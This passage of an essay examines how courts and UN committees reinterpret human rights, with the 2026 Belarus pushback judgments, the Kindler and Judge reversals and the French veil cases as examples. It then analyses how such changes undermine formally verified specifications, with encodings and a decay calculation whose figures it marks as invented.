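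The authorities no longer have to check whether the person would have access to an adequate asylum procedure in the neighbouring state. The judges considered that this check "lacked pertinence" when that state was exploiting the migrants.

Some applicants passed this test and others failed. In the Polish case, the judges found unanimously that the removal of the first applicant on 20 October 2021 violated Article 3, because an interim measure the Court had issued in his case was in force that day. In the Latvian case, they held unanimously that Latvia had violated the rights of the children and of the relatives who accompanied them, since the children could not be adequately protected without their close family. The other adults were not evidently vulnerable and could not show a specific danger, so the judges unanimously found no violation in their removal. The judges held by eleven votes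 to six that the four Cubans also failed the test.

The Court also examined complaints about living conditions, detention, remedies and the right to apply to the Court. *Poland, Lithuania and Latvia violated rights of migrants sent back to Belarus* (Notes from Poland, 2026) reports violations by all three states, so the Court did not clear Lithuania entirely.

The judges also limited the Convention's reach. States owe Convention rights only to people within their jurisdiction, which can extend beyond their territory. In the Polish case, border guards stopped people from crossing at unauthorised points. The majority described the guards' conduct as passive and non-coercive, and on that basis restricted Poland's responsibility for people on the other side of the border. Four judges dissented, according to *A Passive Trap* (Zaruchas, 2026).

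### The standard before 2026

In *Ilias and Ahmed v. Hungary* (2019), the Grand Chamber considered two asylum seekers from Bangladesh whom Hungary sent back to Serbia without examining whether they were refugees. It held that a state may do this only after thoroughly examining whether the person will have access to an adequate asylum procedure in the third country. The authorities had to make this assessment and look for the relevant information on their own initiative. If the guarantees were insufficient, they could not send the person there. Hungary had not examined the matter properly, so the judges found a violation of Article 3 without having to decide whether the two men would have been ill-treated in Serbia.

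By that standard all three states would probably have lost on the removals, because they sent people to Belarus without any such examination. The judges avoided this result by distinguishing the cases. *Ilias and Ahmed* still governs ordinary removals to third countries, and the lighter duty applies only when a hostile state has instrumentalised migration.

Heri (2026) observes in *On Instrumentalizing Migration* that the Court's definition of instrumentalisation, which limits this exception, is slightly narrower than the Declaration's. The Court requires that a third state aim to destabilise its neighbour or the region, in a way liable to put the neighbour's essential functions at risk. The governments had also included hostile non-state actors and cases where the aim was only to exert pressure.

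The Court had already limited migrants' rights in *N.D. and N.T. v. Spain* (2020). Two men, from Mali and Côte d'Ivoire, had climbed the fences around the Spanish enclave of Melilla with a large group, and Spanish guards immediately handed them back to Morocco. The men relied on a protocol to the Convention that separately bans the collective expulsion of foreigners. A Chamber found a violation in 2017, but the Grand Chamber found none. It held that the men were themselves responsible for the lack of individual decisions, because they had stormed the border in a crowd when Spain offered genuine means of legal entry. Kamiński (2026), in *Awaiting the European Court of Human Rights' Judgment on Pushbacks*, notes that this was the second important migration case of the period in which the Chamber and Grand Chamber disagreed.

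This "own conduct" exception concerned collective expulsion, and the Grand Chamber stressed that states must still respect the ban on refoulement when they guard their borders. Thym (2020), in *Menschenrechtliche Trendwende?*, nevertheless asked whether the exception might spread to that ban. Six years later the Court did reduce what the ban requires of authorities at the border with Belarus, but it did so because of what Belarus had done, whereas the two men at Melilla had lost their protection because of their own conduct.

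The timing does not prove that the governments' campaign led to the new rule, though Heri thinks the judges clearly meant to accommodate the states' concerns. The Grand Chamber heard the three cases in February 2025, three months before the open letter, and it had already ruled restrictively in *N.D. and N.T.*, long before anyone drafted the Declaration.

### A restated limit or a narrower right?

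The Court says it safeguarded essential rights and reiterated the limits of the Convention's protections, and this account has some merit. The judges did not accept that having a hostile neighbour suspends Article 3. They found that Poland and Latvia had violated the Convention by removing people in circumstances that governments had called exceptional. They also presented the change as one to procedural duties, meaning what officials must check, and kept the rule against sending people to a real risk of ill-treatment.

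Critics doubt that the two can be separated so neatly. Amnesty International USA's *Europe* (2026) calls the rulings a "devastating blow" to the prohibition of torture. In Border Criminologies' *Legitimising migrant 'instrumentalisation'* (2026), three lawyers from the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights say that the Court limited the scope of protection from torture. Schmalz (2026), in *Nur ausnahmsweise statt absolut*, accepts that the judges confirmed the Convention's general application, but finds their restrictive reading doctrinally doubtful. She writes that people must now either be recognisably vulnerable or have very good legal training and support to be protected at the border. The Polish case partly supports her point, since the applicant who won over his removal had an interim measure from the Court.

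The wording of the new test also supports the critics. Under the general rule, substantial grounds for believing in a real risk are enough. A migrant at an instrumentalised border who is not visibly vulnerable must show a danger that is evident and immediate as well as real. Someone who fears that Belarus will eventually send them back to the country they fled would find that hard to show. The four Cubans were in this position. Lithuania itself granted them refugee status in 2023, yet the majority found no breach of Article 3 in their earlier removals.

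Taken by itself, the judges' reason for abandoning the asylum check is unconvincing. A government that brings people in to push them over its neighbour's border is unlikely to offer them a fair asylum hearing. The answer to the old question of whether they would get one would therefore nearly always be no, and under *Ilias and Ahmed* that answer forbade the removal rather than making the question irrelevant.

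A stronger argument appears in the passages Heri quotes from the Polish judgment. If the states' duties prevented them from returning anyone Belarus sent, other governments could "abuse the Convention" to weaken Europe's borders, and the Convention would lose its effectiveness. This is a serious argument, but it concerns consequences for states, which nobody may weigh against an absolute right. The judges considered those consequences earlier, when deciding what the right requires. Thym had predicted this in June 2026, reasoning that because Article 3 allows no justified interference, the cases would have to be decided on what it requires.

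The critics are right that the reading became narrower, but it is harder to judge whether "devastating" is accurate while the exception covers only instrumentalised migration. The Court made Article 3 stricter for police officers in *Bouyid* in 2015. In 2026 it made the same article less demanding for border guards in one kind of situation. The text did not change in either case. New readings can therefore permit what earlier readings prohibited, as well as the reverse.

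## How do UN committees revise the meaning of rights, and who counts when interpreters disagree?

More than one body interprets the human rights obligations of Poland, Latvia and Lithuania. Besides the European Convention, they have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty that protects many of the same rights. The Covenant's treaty body, the Human Rights Committee in Geneva, wrote in 2018 that states must give all asylum seekers who claim a real risk to their lives in their country of origin access to a procedure that could protect them from return. Since November 2026 the European Court has not required that for everyone whom Belarus sends across the border, so a border guard could meet the Court's standard and still fall short of the Committee's.

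### How the Committee works

The states elect the Committee's 18 members, but the members serve in a personal capacity. According to a UN press release reproduced in *Freedom of Association Does Not Require State Authorisation* (Makiwa, 2026), 175 states have ratified the Covenant, and 116 have also accepted an Optional Protocol that lets individuals complain to the Committee.

The UN Human Rights Committee reviews the reports that states submit on their own records under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It also decides individual complaints, in decisions that the Covenant's first Optional Protocol calls "views", not judgments. It also writes general comments, which tell all the states how it reads a provision. The legal basis for these comments is slender, because Article 40 of the Covenant, which is mainly about the states' reports, only lets the Committee send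 states "such general comments as it may consider appropriate".

States usually lose when the Committee reaches the substance of a complaint. At its July 2025 session, it decided 26 complaints on the merits and found violations in 25, but it rejected another 12 as inadmissible and discontinued 13 (UN Geneva, 2025). The process is slow, and some complaints that a working group prepared for the March 2026 session dated from 2017 (UN Geneva, 2026).

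The Committee's newest text, General Comment 38 on freedom of association, shows how members draft a comment. In July 2025, they decided to write it. A public call for contributions followed in October, according to ODIHR (2026), the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. One member, Hélène Tigroudja, prepared a draft as rapporteur, and UN Geneva (2026) reported that her colleagues completed a first reading in March 2026. The Committee then published the draft, took comments from states and others until 30 June, and issued the final text on 19 November.

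A committee replaces an old comment in the same way, except that it also states that the new comment supersedes the old one. States can object to a draft but cannot vote on it.

### The right to life in 1982 and 2018

Article 6 of the Covenant states that every human being has the inherent right to life and forbids arbitrary killing. It lets states that have not abolished the death penalty impose it only for "the most serious crimes". The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 6* (1982) explains the article in seven paragraphs. The article had not changed by 2018, when members adopted the Committee's *General comment No. 36* to replace that comment and a 1984 comment on nuclear weapons, but the new comment has seventy paragraphs. A UN Human Rights Committee (2018) meeting record from that October shows members still amending the seventh revised draft.

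| Subject | General Comment 6 (1982) | General Comment 36 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | "A quite exceptional measure", for the most serious crimes only | For intentional killing only, and never mandatory; states that have abolished it may not bring it back |
| Removal to another country | Not mentioned | No removal to a real risk of a violation of the right to life |
| Abortion | Not mentioned | States must provide access where the woman's life and health are at risk, or where the pregnancy would cause her substantial pain or suffering |
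| Assisted dying | Not mentioned | States that allow it must verify that the patient's decision is free and informed |
| Hunger and disease | "Desirable" to reduce infant mortality and malnutrition | States should address general threats to life, including hunger, homelessness and industrial accidents |
| Environment | Not mentioned | States should protect the environment against pollution and climate change |
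| People abroad | Not mentioned | States owe duties to people whose lives their activities affect directly and foreseeably |
| Weapons | States must try to avert war, especially thermonuclear war | No autonomous weapons unless someone has established that their use conforms with Article 6 |

Some of these changes made the right more precise. In 1982 a government could argue that large-scale drug trafficking was among the most serious crimes. In 2018 the Committee explicitly excluded it, along with armed robbery, piracy and attempted murder. An engineer would find "intentional killing" much easier to formalise than "quite exceptional". But the Committee also added new phrases, such as "substantial pain or suffering", that are as hard to define as "degrading treatment".

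When states drafted the Covenant, they did not all regard the death penalty as cruel, inhuman or degrading in itself. In paragraph 51, the Committee wrote that later agreements among states, or practice that establishes such agreement, may lead to the conclusion that it always is. Every execution would then breach Article 7, the Covenant's ban on torture and ill-treatment. The Committee had not yet reached that conclusion, but it thought states might already have made considerable progress towards such an agreement, since more of them were ratifying a protocol on abolition or had stopped carrying out executions. The 2018 reading may therefore change after someone encodes it.

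### Two reversals

Much of General Comment 36 came out of individual complaints, including the rule that a state without the death penalty may not send someone to face it elsewhere. The Committee had first decided that a state could do this.

Joseph Kindler was convicted of murder in Pennsylvania and fled to Canada, which had abolished the death penalty for ordinary crimes. Canada extradited him without asking the United States to promise not to execute him. In *Kindler v. Canada* (1993) the Committee found no violation. It read the general right to life together with the paragraph that allows the death penalty for the most serious crimes. It concluded that Canada had to consider seeking a promise but did not necessarily have to get one.

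Roger Judge had also escaped to Canada after a death sentence in Pennsylvania. He served ten years there for robbery, and in August 1998 Canada deported him hours after a court refused to stop the removal. When he complained to the Committee, Canada relied on *Kindler*. In *Judge v. Canada* (2003), the Committee acknowledged that its decisions should be consistent, but held that exceptional situations can require a review, especially where life is at stake. It cited a broadening international consensus against the death penalty and a 2001 ruling in which Canada's Supreme Court had required assurances in all but exceptional cases. Members called the Covenant a "living instrument", a phrase borrowed from the European Court.

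They also offered a textual argument. The paragraph on the death penalty begins "In countries which have not abolished the death penalty", so only those countries can use the exception. Canada had abolished it, so it was bound by the general duty to protect life. The argument is good, but the text was the same in 1993, which suggests that the new interpretation came mostly from the change in opinion.

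Canada objected that the Committee should judge its conduct by the law as it stood in 1998. The Committee answered that it should in principle interpret rights as of the time it examines a case, not the time of the alleged violation. Canada had thus violated the Covenant by doing what the Committee's published reading allowed at the time. The Committee also found that Canada had removed Judge before he could use an available appeal, a second ground that did not depend on the new reading.

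The other reversal concerned people who refuse military service. In *L. T. K. v. Finland* (1985), the UN Human Rights Committee considered a complaint from a Finn who had received nine months in prison for refusing to serve in the army, although he had offered to do alternative service. The Committee declared the complaint inadmissible because the Covenant "does not provide for the right to conscientious objection". It relied mainly on Article 8, which bans forced labour but exempts military service and, "in countries where conscientious objection is recognized", any substitute for it. That wording suggests countries are free not to recognise conscientious objection.

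In 1993 the Committee wrote in a general comment that a right to conscientious objection to military service could be derived from Article 18, on freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It applied this reading in *Yoon and Choi v. Republic of Korea* (2006), a complaint by two Jehovah's Witnesses whom South Korean courts had convicted. The Committee now held that Article 8 "neither recognizes nor excludes" the right. South Korea could restrict the men's freedom to act on their religion only if the restriction was necessary, for example for public safety, and it had not shown this.

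Ruth Wedgwood, an American member, dissented. She thought generous states should respect conscientious objectors but found no duty to do so in the text, since nobody may refuse to pay taxes on grounds of conscience. The majority had observed that more and more states with conscription offered an alternative to military service. She replied that the Committee had no information on how many did not.

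Another member, Hipólito Solari-Yrigoyen, agreed that Korea had violated the Covenant but wanted to rely on the part of Article 18 that allows no restrictions. A majority later adopted a similar approach, although some members objected that the reasons for the change were unpersuasive. Conscientious objectors won their cases under either approach, but a formal rule based on the earlier one must include a test of necessity that takes account of the state's reasons, while a rule based on the later one leaves those reasons out.

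### New readings in 2025 and 2026

General Comment 38 was the Committee's first on Article 22, which protects freedom of association. Shortly before the Committee adopted it, Lipott (2026) noted in *Sixty Years on, UN Is Finally Interpreting Freedom of Association* that the article had gone without an authoritative interpretation since 1966. The Committee had still ruled against states in individual cases under Article 22. In April 2026, for instance, it found that Bulgaria had violated the article by refusing to register an ethnic Macedonian rights group. Scoop's *Bulgaria Violated Freedom Of Association By Denying Registration* quotes a Committee member who linked that case to the draft comment.

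Article 22 allows restrictions for a short list of purposes, including national security and public order. *UN Issues Progressive New Guidance on Freedom of Association* (Marquez, 2026) quotes the Committee's conclusion that the right covers funding from abroad, and that the list does not include "national sovereignty" or protection from "foreign interference" when governments misuse them to target associations. According to the UN press release, using artificial intelligence and biometrics without proper safeguards can deter people from associating. Governments with "foreign agent" laws had no vote on this reading and have an obvious reason to reject parts of it.

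Other committees also issued new texts. The blog post *3185th Meeting, 116th Session, Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD)* (2025) records the final adoption of two comments on xenophobia that the racial discrimination committee wrote with the committee on migrant workers. Joint drafting can keep two interpreters from contradicting each other. In August 2026 the racial discrimination committee adopted a recommendation on reparatory justice for colonialism and slavery, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Closes One Hundred and Eighteenth* (2026). UN Geneva (2026) reported that the disability committee was still drafting three general comments in March 2026.

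The UN's financial crisis has slowed this work. The Human Rights Committee postponed its October 2025 session by five months, and the Committee against Torture lost five weeks of meetings in a year, according to UN Geneva (2026). An interpretation that a committee wants to revise may therefore stay in force because the UN lacks the money for the committee to meet.

### What the committees' readings are worth in law

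According to the UN press release, the Optional Protocol legally obliges states "to comply in good faith" with the Committee's views. The Committee argues that a state that joins the Protocol accepts the Committee's competence to determine whether there has been a violation, and that the Covenant already requires a remedy for violations. But the Protocol contains nothing like Article 46 of the European Convention, and many governments regard views as recommendations. General comments have even less textual support. In 1995 the United States, responding to a general comment on treaty reservations, denied that the Committee could issue binding interpretations.

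In 2010 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, took a middle position on the Human Rights Committee's interpretations of the Covenant. It said that it should give them "great weight", for the sake of clarity and consistency, but had no obligation to follow them. The case concerned Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom the government of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo expelled after he had lived there for about three decades. Article 13 of the Covenant allows a state to expel a foreigner who is there lawfully only by a decision "in accordance with law". The judges held that the national law must itself be compatible with the Covenant and that the expulsion must not be arbitrary. The Committee's case law supported this reading, but the judges had already reached it themselves, so giving weight to the Committee did not require them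 to change their view.

In *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* (2021), the International Court of Justice disagreed with the UN's racial discrimination committee. The Emirates had broken off relations with Qatar in 2017 and ordered Qataris to leave. Qatar sued under the UN convention on racial discrimination, which covers distinctions based on "national or ethnic origin". The committee had said in a 2004 recommendation that differences in treatment based on citizenship can amount to discrimination under the convention. The judges held by eleven votes to six that "national origin" does not include current nationality, because a person has an origin from birth but can change nationality. They said they had considered the committee's reading but reached a different conclusion by applying the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation.

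After *Qatar*, "great weight" looks more like a duty to take a committee's reading seriously than a presumption that it is right. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had been just as cautious in 2018. It concluded that a treaty body's statement may lead to an agreement or practice among states that counts under the Vienna Convention, but that nobody should presume a silent state accepts the statement. A committee therefore cannot prove that states agree with it by pointing to a lack of protest. The Commission left open what else such statements might contribute.

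The International Court of Justice cannot settle every such disagreement either. Its judgments bind only the states in the case, and it can hear a case only if those states have accepted its jurisdiction.

### The veil in France

In 2010 the French parliament banned people from covering their faces in public, with exceptions that include sport, medical reasons and artistic events. The penalty is a fine of up to 150 euros, a citizenship course, or both. The ban mainly affects Muslim women who wear the niqab or burqa.

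A French Muslim woman challenged France's ban on covering the face in public at the European Court of Human Rights. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the Grand Chamber rejected most of the government's reasons for the ban. It held that a blanket ban was disproportionate to any need to identify people, and that a state could not invoke equality between the sexes against a practice that women themselves defended. But it accepted that showing one's face matters to "living together", and that protecting this could fall under "the rights and freedoms of others", one of the grounds on which the Convention allows states to restrict religion. The court gave France wide discretion, known as a "margin of appreciation", and found by fifteen votes to two that the ban did not violate religious freedom.

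Four years later the Human Rights Committee considered the same law. Police had stopped Sonia Yaker in Nantes in 2011, and a court had fined her for wearing a niqab. In *Yaker v. France* (2018) the Committee found that France had violated her freedom of religion and her right not to suffer discrimination. It considered "living together" too vague, and held that the Covenant protects neither a right to interact with anyone one meets in public nor a right not to be disturbed by a veil. It asked France to compensate her and to review the law, but France kept the law.

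The one relevant difference in the treaties' wording is that the Covenant allows restrictions that protect the "fundamental" rights and freedoms of others, while the Convention omits "fundamental". This helps the Committee's position, because "living together" is hard to describe as anyone's fundamental right. The larger difference is in method. The Court deferred to the national parliament on a contested social question, whereas the Committee, which generally does not apply a margin of appreciation, asked France to prove that the ban was necessary.

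Each body was interpreting its own treaty, so neither had to defer to the other. France can comply with both by repealing the ban, since the Court allowed the ban but did not require it.

### Choosing an interpreter

A company that sells street-camera software to the French police would have to choose whether its specification follows the Court or the Committee. Under the Court's interpretation, the software may report a veiled woman to an officer who will fine her, but the Committee's interpretation forbids this. A verifier cannot check the requirement "The system shall comply with human rights law" until somebody specifies whose interpretation applies and what happens when interpreters disagree.

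A company could follow whichever body can bind the state where its system operates. In France this favours the European Court of Human Rights, and it matches what the state must do. But some states, such as South Korea, have no regional human rights court. The rule would also give the same woman different protection on either side of a border, which is awkward for rights that are supposed to belong to everyone.

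If the most recent ruling always prevailed, the Committee's view would apply on veils and the Court's at the Belarusian border, only because of the order in which the cases came up.

A more principled rule is to follow the reading that protects the individual most. Both treaties lend this rule some support, because each forbids using the treaty to cut back rights that people have under other laws. The rule works well for the veil but badly when two people's rights conflict. In General Comment 36, for instance, the Committee tells states to remove barriers to abortion caused by doctors' conscientious refusals. Protecting the patient more means protecting the doctor less, and the rule does not determine whose protection counts. The rule would also cancel any narrowing of a right as long as one other interpreter kept the wider reading, so the Belarus exception would never take effect in the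 specification. Critics of those judgments would welcome that, but the 46 governments that adopted the Chișinău Declaration would have good reason to say that the engineers had overruled a court.

Choosing an interpreter therefore partly decides what people's rights are, and a software company has no particular authority to make that choice. If a national law named the interpreter instead, the state would be choosing who judges complaints against it, as France would have done in Yaker's case.

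## What does a new ruling do to an existing proof?

Suppose a company has chosen the European Court as its interpreter and verified its system against the Court's reading of a right. Call the system S, the world model M and the specification φ(t), where t is the date of the reading. The verifier has then proved:

*System S in world model M satisfies φ(t).*

This theorem stays true after a later ruling, but it shows that S respects the right as the Court now reads it only if φ(t) still matches that reading. After a new ruling, the relevant condition is φ(t+1), so the value of the old proof depends on how φ(t) compares with φ(t+1).

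Nothing in the software signals that a ruling has changed how a right is interpreted. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of work on formally verified software, an update to a standard library can make proofs in other programs fail. The proof checker then reports an error the next time someone runs it. Some projects also track whether a person has confirmed that a formal statement means what it should. *ProofPatch* (2026), a tool for the proof assistant Lean, manages such reviews, and its description mentions a library that stores each approval with a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved statement. If the fingerprint changes, the library marks the approval as stale. A judgment from the European Court of Human Rights does not change the formal statement, so the approval still looks current. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that check during operation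 whether the world still fits the model's assumptions, but these would not help either, because a judgment changes nothing on the road.

### Four ways the new rule can compare with the old

We can think of a specification as the set of behaviours it permits. The proof shows that everything S can do in M is in that set. The cell-allocation system from earlier, for example, must give each prisoner at least three square metres. The rulings in this example are imaginary.

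If the Court lowered the minimum to 2.5 square metres, the new condition would be weaker. φ(t+1) would permit every behaviour that φ(t) permits, so φ(t) would imply φ(t+1) and the old proof would still show compliance. *Refinement-Based Specification* (2014) arranges requirements in layers from abstract to concrete. When an existing requirement implies a new one, the paper's procedure puts the new requirement in the old one's place and moves the old one down a layer, as a more detailed way of meeting the new one.

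The system is now stricter than the Convention. That may be harmless, but it may also deny a place to someone entitled to it under national law, such as a prisoner waiting for a transfer closer to home. If the engineers relax the system in response, they may undermine other proofs. For example, another team may have verified the ventilation on the assumption that no cell would hold more people than the old rule allowed. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), which concerns machine-checked proofs about software libraries, lets engineers weaken a guarantee only if it still provides the results that later steps need. It also requires them to recheck everything that depends directly or indirectly on the changed specification.

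If the Court raised the minimum to four square metres, the old proof would no longer be enough, because it shows only that nobody gets less than three. The system might still comply with the new rule, for instance in a half-empty prison, but the engineers would have to run the verifier again to check. It would return a new proof, a cell assignment that breaks the new rule, or no answer in the time available.

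The new condition could also be neither weaker nor stronger than the old one. If the Court required four square metres in cells for three or more people but accepted 2.5 in cells for two, the old system would be too lax about large cells and needlessly strict about small ones. Most specifications have many clauses, though, and the proofs of the unchanged clauses would still hold.

New proofs have traditionally taken enough work to discourage change. *QED at Large* cites a review of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, which found that verification had created "a powerful disincentive" to altering the kernel. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) describes how the Verisoft XT project at first copied each change in the production code into the version it was verifying. This took time away from verification, and the team later stopped updating that version. Many engineers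 and researchers interviewed for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) had trouble maintaining proofs. The consensus was to verify only "frozen" code, but case law can still change after a company freezes its code.

The work is becoming easier to automate. In *Function Contracts and Beyond*, AI agents work on separate proofs in parallel, while a coordinating agent pauses any task whose specification is changing. This should make it easier to update a proof when the new rule is stronger than the old one, or neither stronger nor weaker. It helps less when nobody can state the new rule in the model's terms.

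### When the world model lacks the words

Suppose the Court held that prisoners in shared cells must be able to sleep without constant disturbance. M describes floor areas and occupants but not noise, so φ(t+1) contains a term that has no meaning in M. The verifier therefore cannot return "satisfied" or "violated".

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to be detailed enough to express the specification. They also explain that modellers leave out detail because a more abstract model can be easier to verify, though somewhat less accurate. If an engineer leaves out everything the current interpretation does not need, the proof is easier, but the model is more likely to lack a term that a later ruling requires.

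To deal with the sleep ruling, the engineers would have to represent noise in the model and work out how each cell assignment affects it, which would probably require new data. S might also need a new sensor or database field, since it cannot act on noise it has no information about. Only then could the engineers write φ(t+1) and begin a proof.

The old guarantee may not hold for the richer model, M′, because the verifier proved it only for M. It carries over if M is a sound abstraction of M′, which means roughly that M already allowed for everything that can happen in M′. If the new data showed that guards move prisoners out of noisy cells at night, which M had treated as impossible, the engineers would also have to prove the three-metre rule again.

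The engineers cannot avoid this work by rewording the rule. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" safety conditions, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety, and the engineers might try one that requires a single cell for every prisoner. But they could not prove that single cells are quiet enough, because M does not represent noise. The only safe option left in M is to assign nobody to a cell, and a prison cannot use a system that does that.

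Once the engineers have built M′, they can compare the old and new conditions in it. The new condition will again be weaker than the old one, stronger, or neither.

### What rulings change

The relation between the old and new conditions depends partly on which element of a right the interpreter has altered.

| What changes | Example | Usual effect on the specification |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold | *Selmouni* (1999): acts once classed as inhuman treatment can count as torture | Stronger or weaker, depending on the direction; the old model often suffices |
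| An exception | *Judge* (2003): a state without the death penalty may no longer send someone to face it elsewhere | Stronger when an exception disappears, weaker when one is added |
| Who is protected | *Yoon and Choi* (2006): conscientious objectors gain protection | Stronger when the group grows, weaker when it shrinks |
| A positive duty | *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024): states must set climate targets and act on them | Stronger, and inaction no longer complies |
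| A relevant fact | *Bouyid* (2015): whether a person's own conduct made police force strictly necessary | Often impossible to state until someone extends the model |

*Selmouni* and *Bouyid* both raised the standard of protection, but they would affect a proof differently. The security robot certified in 2014 had a model that measured suffering but did not record what the other person was doing. The *Bouyid* test depends on what that person was doing, so lowering the permitted level of suffering would not capture it. Under a lower limit, the robot could still give an unnecessary slap that hurt too little to count, and it might be unable to restrain a violent attacker.

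Positive duties, which require action, cause a different problem. A system can obey any list of prohibitions by doing nothing, so inaction is a natural fallback when it is uncertain. But inaction can breach a positive duty, and Switzerland lost in *KlimaSeniorinnen* because of what it had failed to do. A valid proof that a system obeys every prohibition therefore doesn't show that it fulfils its positive duties.

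### Encoding *Goodwin*

*Goodwin*, the 2002 judgment on legal recognition for transgender people, is fairly easy to encode. Let Reassigned(p) mean that person p has had gender reassignment surgery, Applied(p) that p has asked for recognition, and Recognised(p) that the state treats p as having the acquired gender for legal purposes.

```
Reading in 1998:
  no condition on Recognised(p)

Reading in 2002:
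  for every person p,
    if Reassigned(p) and Applied(p)
    then Recognised(p)
```

The first entry is empty because the Court then left the decision to each state, so a state complied whether it granted or refused recognition. The new condition is therefore stronger. In 1998, someone could have correctly proved in a few lines that a British register complied with the Convention on this point. By 2002, that proof would no longer have shown that a register refusing every application complied.

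The engineers might also have lacked the predicate Reassigned, since English law determined sex only by biology at birth. But the state had the information. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Christine Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (2002) describes a social security file marked "sensitive", which only staff of a particular grade could open and which still recorded Ms Goodwin as male. Extending the model would mostly have meant connecting existing records. The predicate simplifies the judges' reasoning, because they also gave weight to the social role a person had taken on, which is harder to record in a database.

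The result changes if the engineers started from English law instead of the Convention. A pensions system would have contained something like this:

```
LegalSex(p) = BirthSex(p)

PensionDue(p) if
  LegalSex(p) = female and Age(p) >= 60
  or LegalSex(p) = male and Age(p) >= 65
```

The obvious repair is to redefine LegalSex(p) as the acquired sex for anyone who has been through reassignment. This would give trans women their pensions five years earlier, as Ms Goodwin wanted, but make trans men wait five years longer, which nobody had asked the judges to consider. The new specification is neither weaker nor stronger than the old one, because it adds one entitlement and removes another. When several rules share a definition, an engineer who changes it to comply with a ruling on one rule also changes the outcomes under the other rules.

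### Encoding the Belarus judgments

To express the November 2026 judgments on removals to Belarus in formal rules, we need many more new terms. One is SummaryRemoval(p, c), which means that a state sends person p to country c without examining p's asylum claim.

```
Reading in 2019:
  SummaryRemoval(p, c) only if
    not RealRisk(p, c)
    and AsylumAccessChecked(p, c)
    and AsylumAccessAdequate(p, c)

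Reading in November 2026:
  if Instrumentalising(c) then
    SummaryRemoval(p, c) only if
      Screened(p)
      and not EvidentlyVulnerable(p)
      and not CloseFamilyOfVulnerable(p)
      and not EvidentImmediateRisk(p, c)
  otherwise
    apply the reading in 2019
```

An engineer with a model from 2019 could not have written the second rule on the day of the judgments. That model would have described how country c treats the people sent there and how its asylum procedure works. But Instrumentalising(c) depends on what c's government is trying to do and on the risk to the target state's essential functions, which include, in the passage Heri quotes, its ability to meet its own human rights obligations. Sensors at a fence don't record a government's aim, and assessing the risk requires a forecast about an entire country.

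Some predicates about individuals are harder to formalise than others. The European Court of Human Rights gave only examples of evident vulnerability, so there is no complete list from which to define EvidentlyVulnerable. EvidentImmediateRisk depends partly on what evidence the person has produced and whether they have a valid reason for lacking more, so a migrant's protection may depend on the contents of a case file. An interim measure like the one that protected the Afghan applicant is easy to formalise because a database can store its dates.

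Screened(p) represents the positive duty to look for people at particular risk before removing anyone. The engineers would also need a predicate for jurisdiction. In the Polish case, jurisdiction depended on the border guards' passive conduct, as Zaruchas noted, so someone would have to decide whether an automatic gate staying shut also counts as passive conduct.

After the engineers have extended the model, the new condition looks weaker, but whether it is depends on which cases the model allows. For example, the model might include a child whom an instrumentalising state would treat well and whose asylum claim it would hear properly. The 2019 rule permits the child's summary removal, but the 2026 rule forbids it because the child is evidently vulnerable. If the model allows even one such case, the new condition is neither weaker nor stronger than the old one.

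The engineers can rule this case out by assuming that an instrumentalising state never provides an adequate asylum procedure. The 2019 rule then forbids every summary removal to such a state, while the 2026 rule permits some, so the new condition is weaker. The judges came close to making this assumption when they explained why they dropped the asylum check. But the comparison between the two rules then depends on a claim about how governments behave.

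Under that assumption, a border system verified against the 2019 rule still complies with Article 3. But it would refuse some removals that the Court now reads the article as allowing, such as those of the four Cubans, even if national law ordered them.

Another engineer might reasonably keep "not RealRisk(p, c)" in the new branch, because the judges restated the general ban on removing people to places where they face a real risk. The version above omits the condition because the judges found no violation in removing applicants outside the two protected categories. The choice determines whether a person whose danger is real but not evident could be removed, and a proof of either version would be equally valid.

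### A worked example of decay

The figures in this example are invented. A verifier has proved that a system breaks its rule with probability at most 0.001 per action. The relevant interpretations change once a decade on average. Nobody updates the system after a change, and 2 per cent of its actions then violate the new interpretation.

If changes arrive at random and at a constant rate, the probability of no change in five years is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. The probability of at least one change is therefore about 0.39. For an action chosen at random after five years, the bound on the probability of a violation is:

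0.001 + (1 − e^(−0.5)) × 0.02 ≈ 0.009

This is about nine times the certified figure. The same calculation gives roughly 0.003 after one year and 0.014 after ten.

The figure of 0.009 is a weighted average of two cases. There is a 0.61 probability that the reading has not changed and the bound is still 0.001, and a 0.39 probability that it has changed and the bound is 0.021, 21 times the certified figure. For a system that makes 10,000 decisions a year, the change raises the upper bound on expected annual violations from 10 to 210.

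Several of the assumptions could be wrong without changing the result much. Rulings tend to come in clusters, as the three Belarus judgments did, so the rate is not constant. The formula also assumes that a second change makes no more actions unlawful. If each change made another 2 per cent of actions unlawful, the five-year bound would be 0.011. The assumption that nobody updates the system matters more. If engineers always updated it within six months of a ruling, the bound would be about 0.002. The calculation leaves out rulings that only weaken the rule, since they create no new violations.

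The bound depends most on the 2 per cent, the share of the system's actions that a new ruling makes unlawful. If that share stays the same, the bound cannot exceed 0.021, however often the law changes. But at the same rate of legal change, a ruling that made half of the system's actions unlawful would raise the five-year bound to about 0.2. The share is also the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on the content of a future judgment. For the border system it could be zero, given the assumption about asylum procedures. After *Goodwin*, by contrast, a register that refused recognition to everyone would have been wrong about every applicant who had been through reassignment.

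An average over all actions can hide such a pattern, and rights are supposed to protect people from this kind of averaging. If those applicants accounted for 2 per cent of the register's decisions, its violation rate would be 2 per cent, although it would have refused every one of them.

A second system would not help as a safeguard if its engineers had used the same interpretation. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two redundant components, each with a failure rate of at most 1/n, have a combined failure rate of at most 1/n² if their failures are independent. But two systems verified against the same outdated interpretation would fail in the same cases from the day of the ruling, so their failures would not be independent.

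## What is lost, and what is gained, by fixing today's reading?

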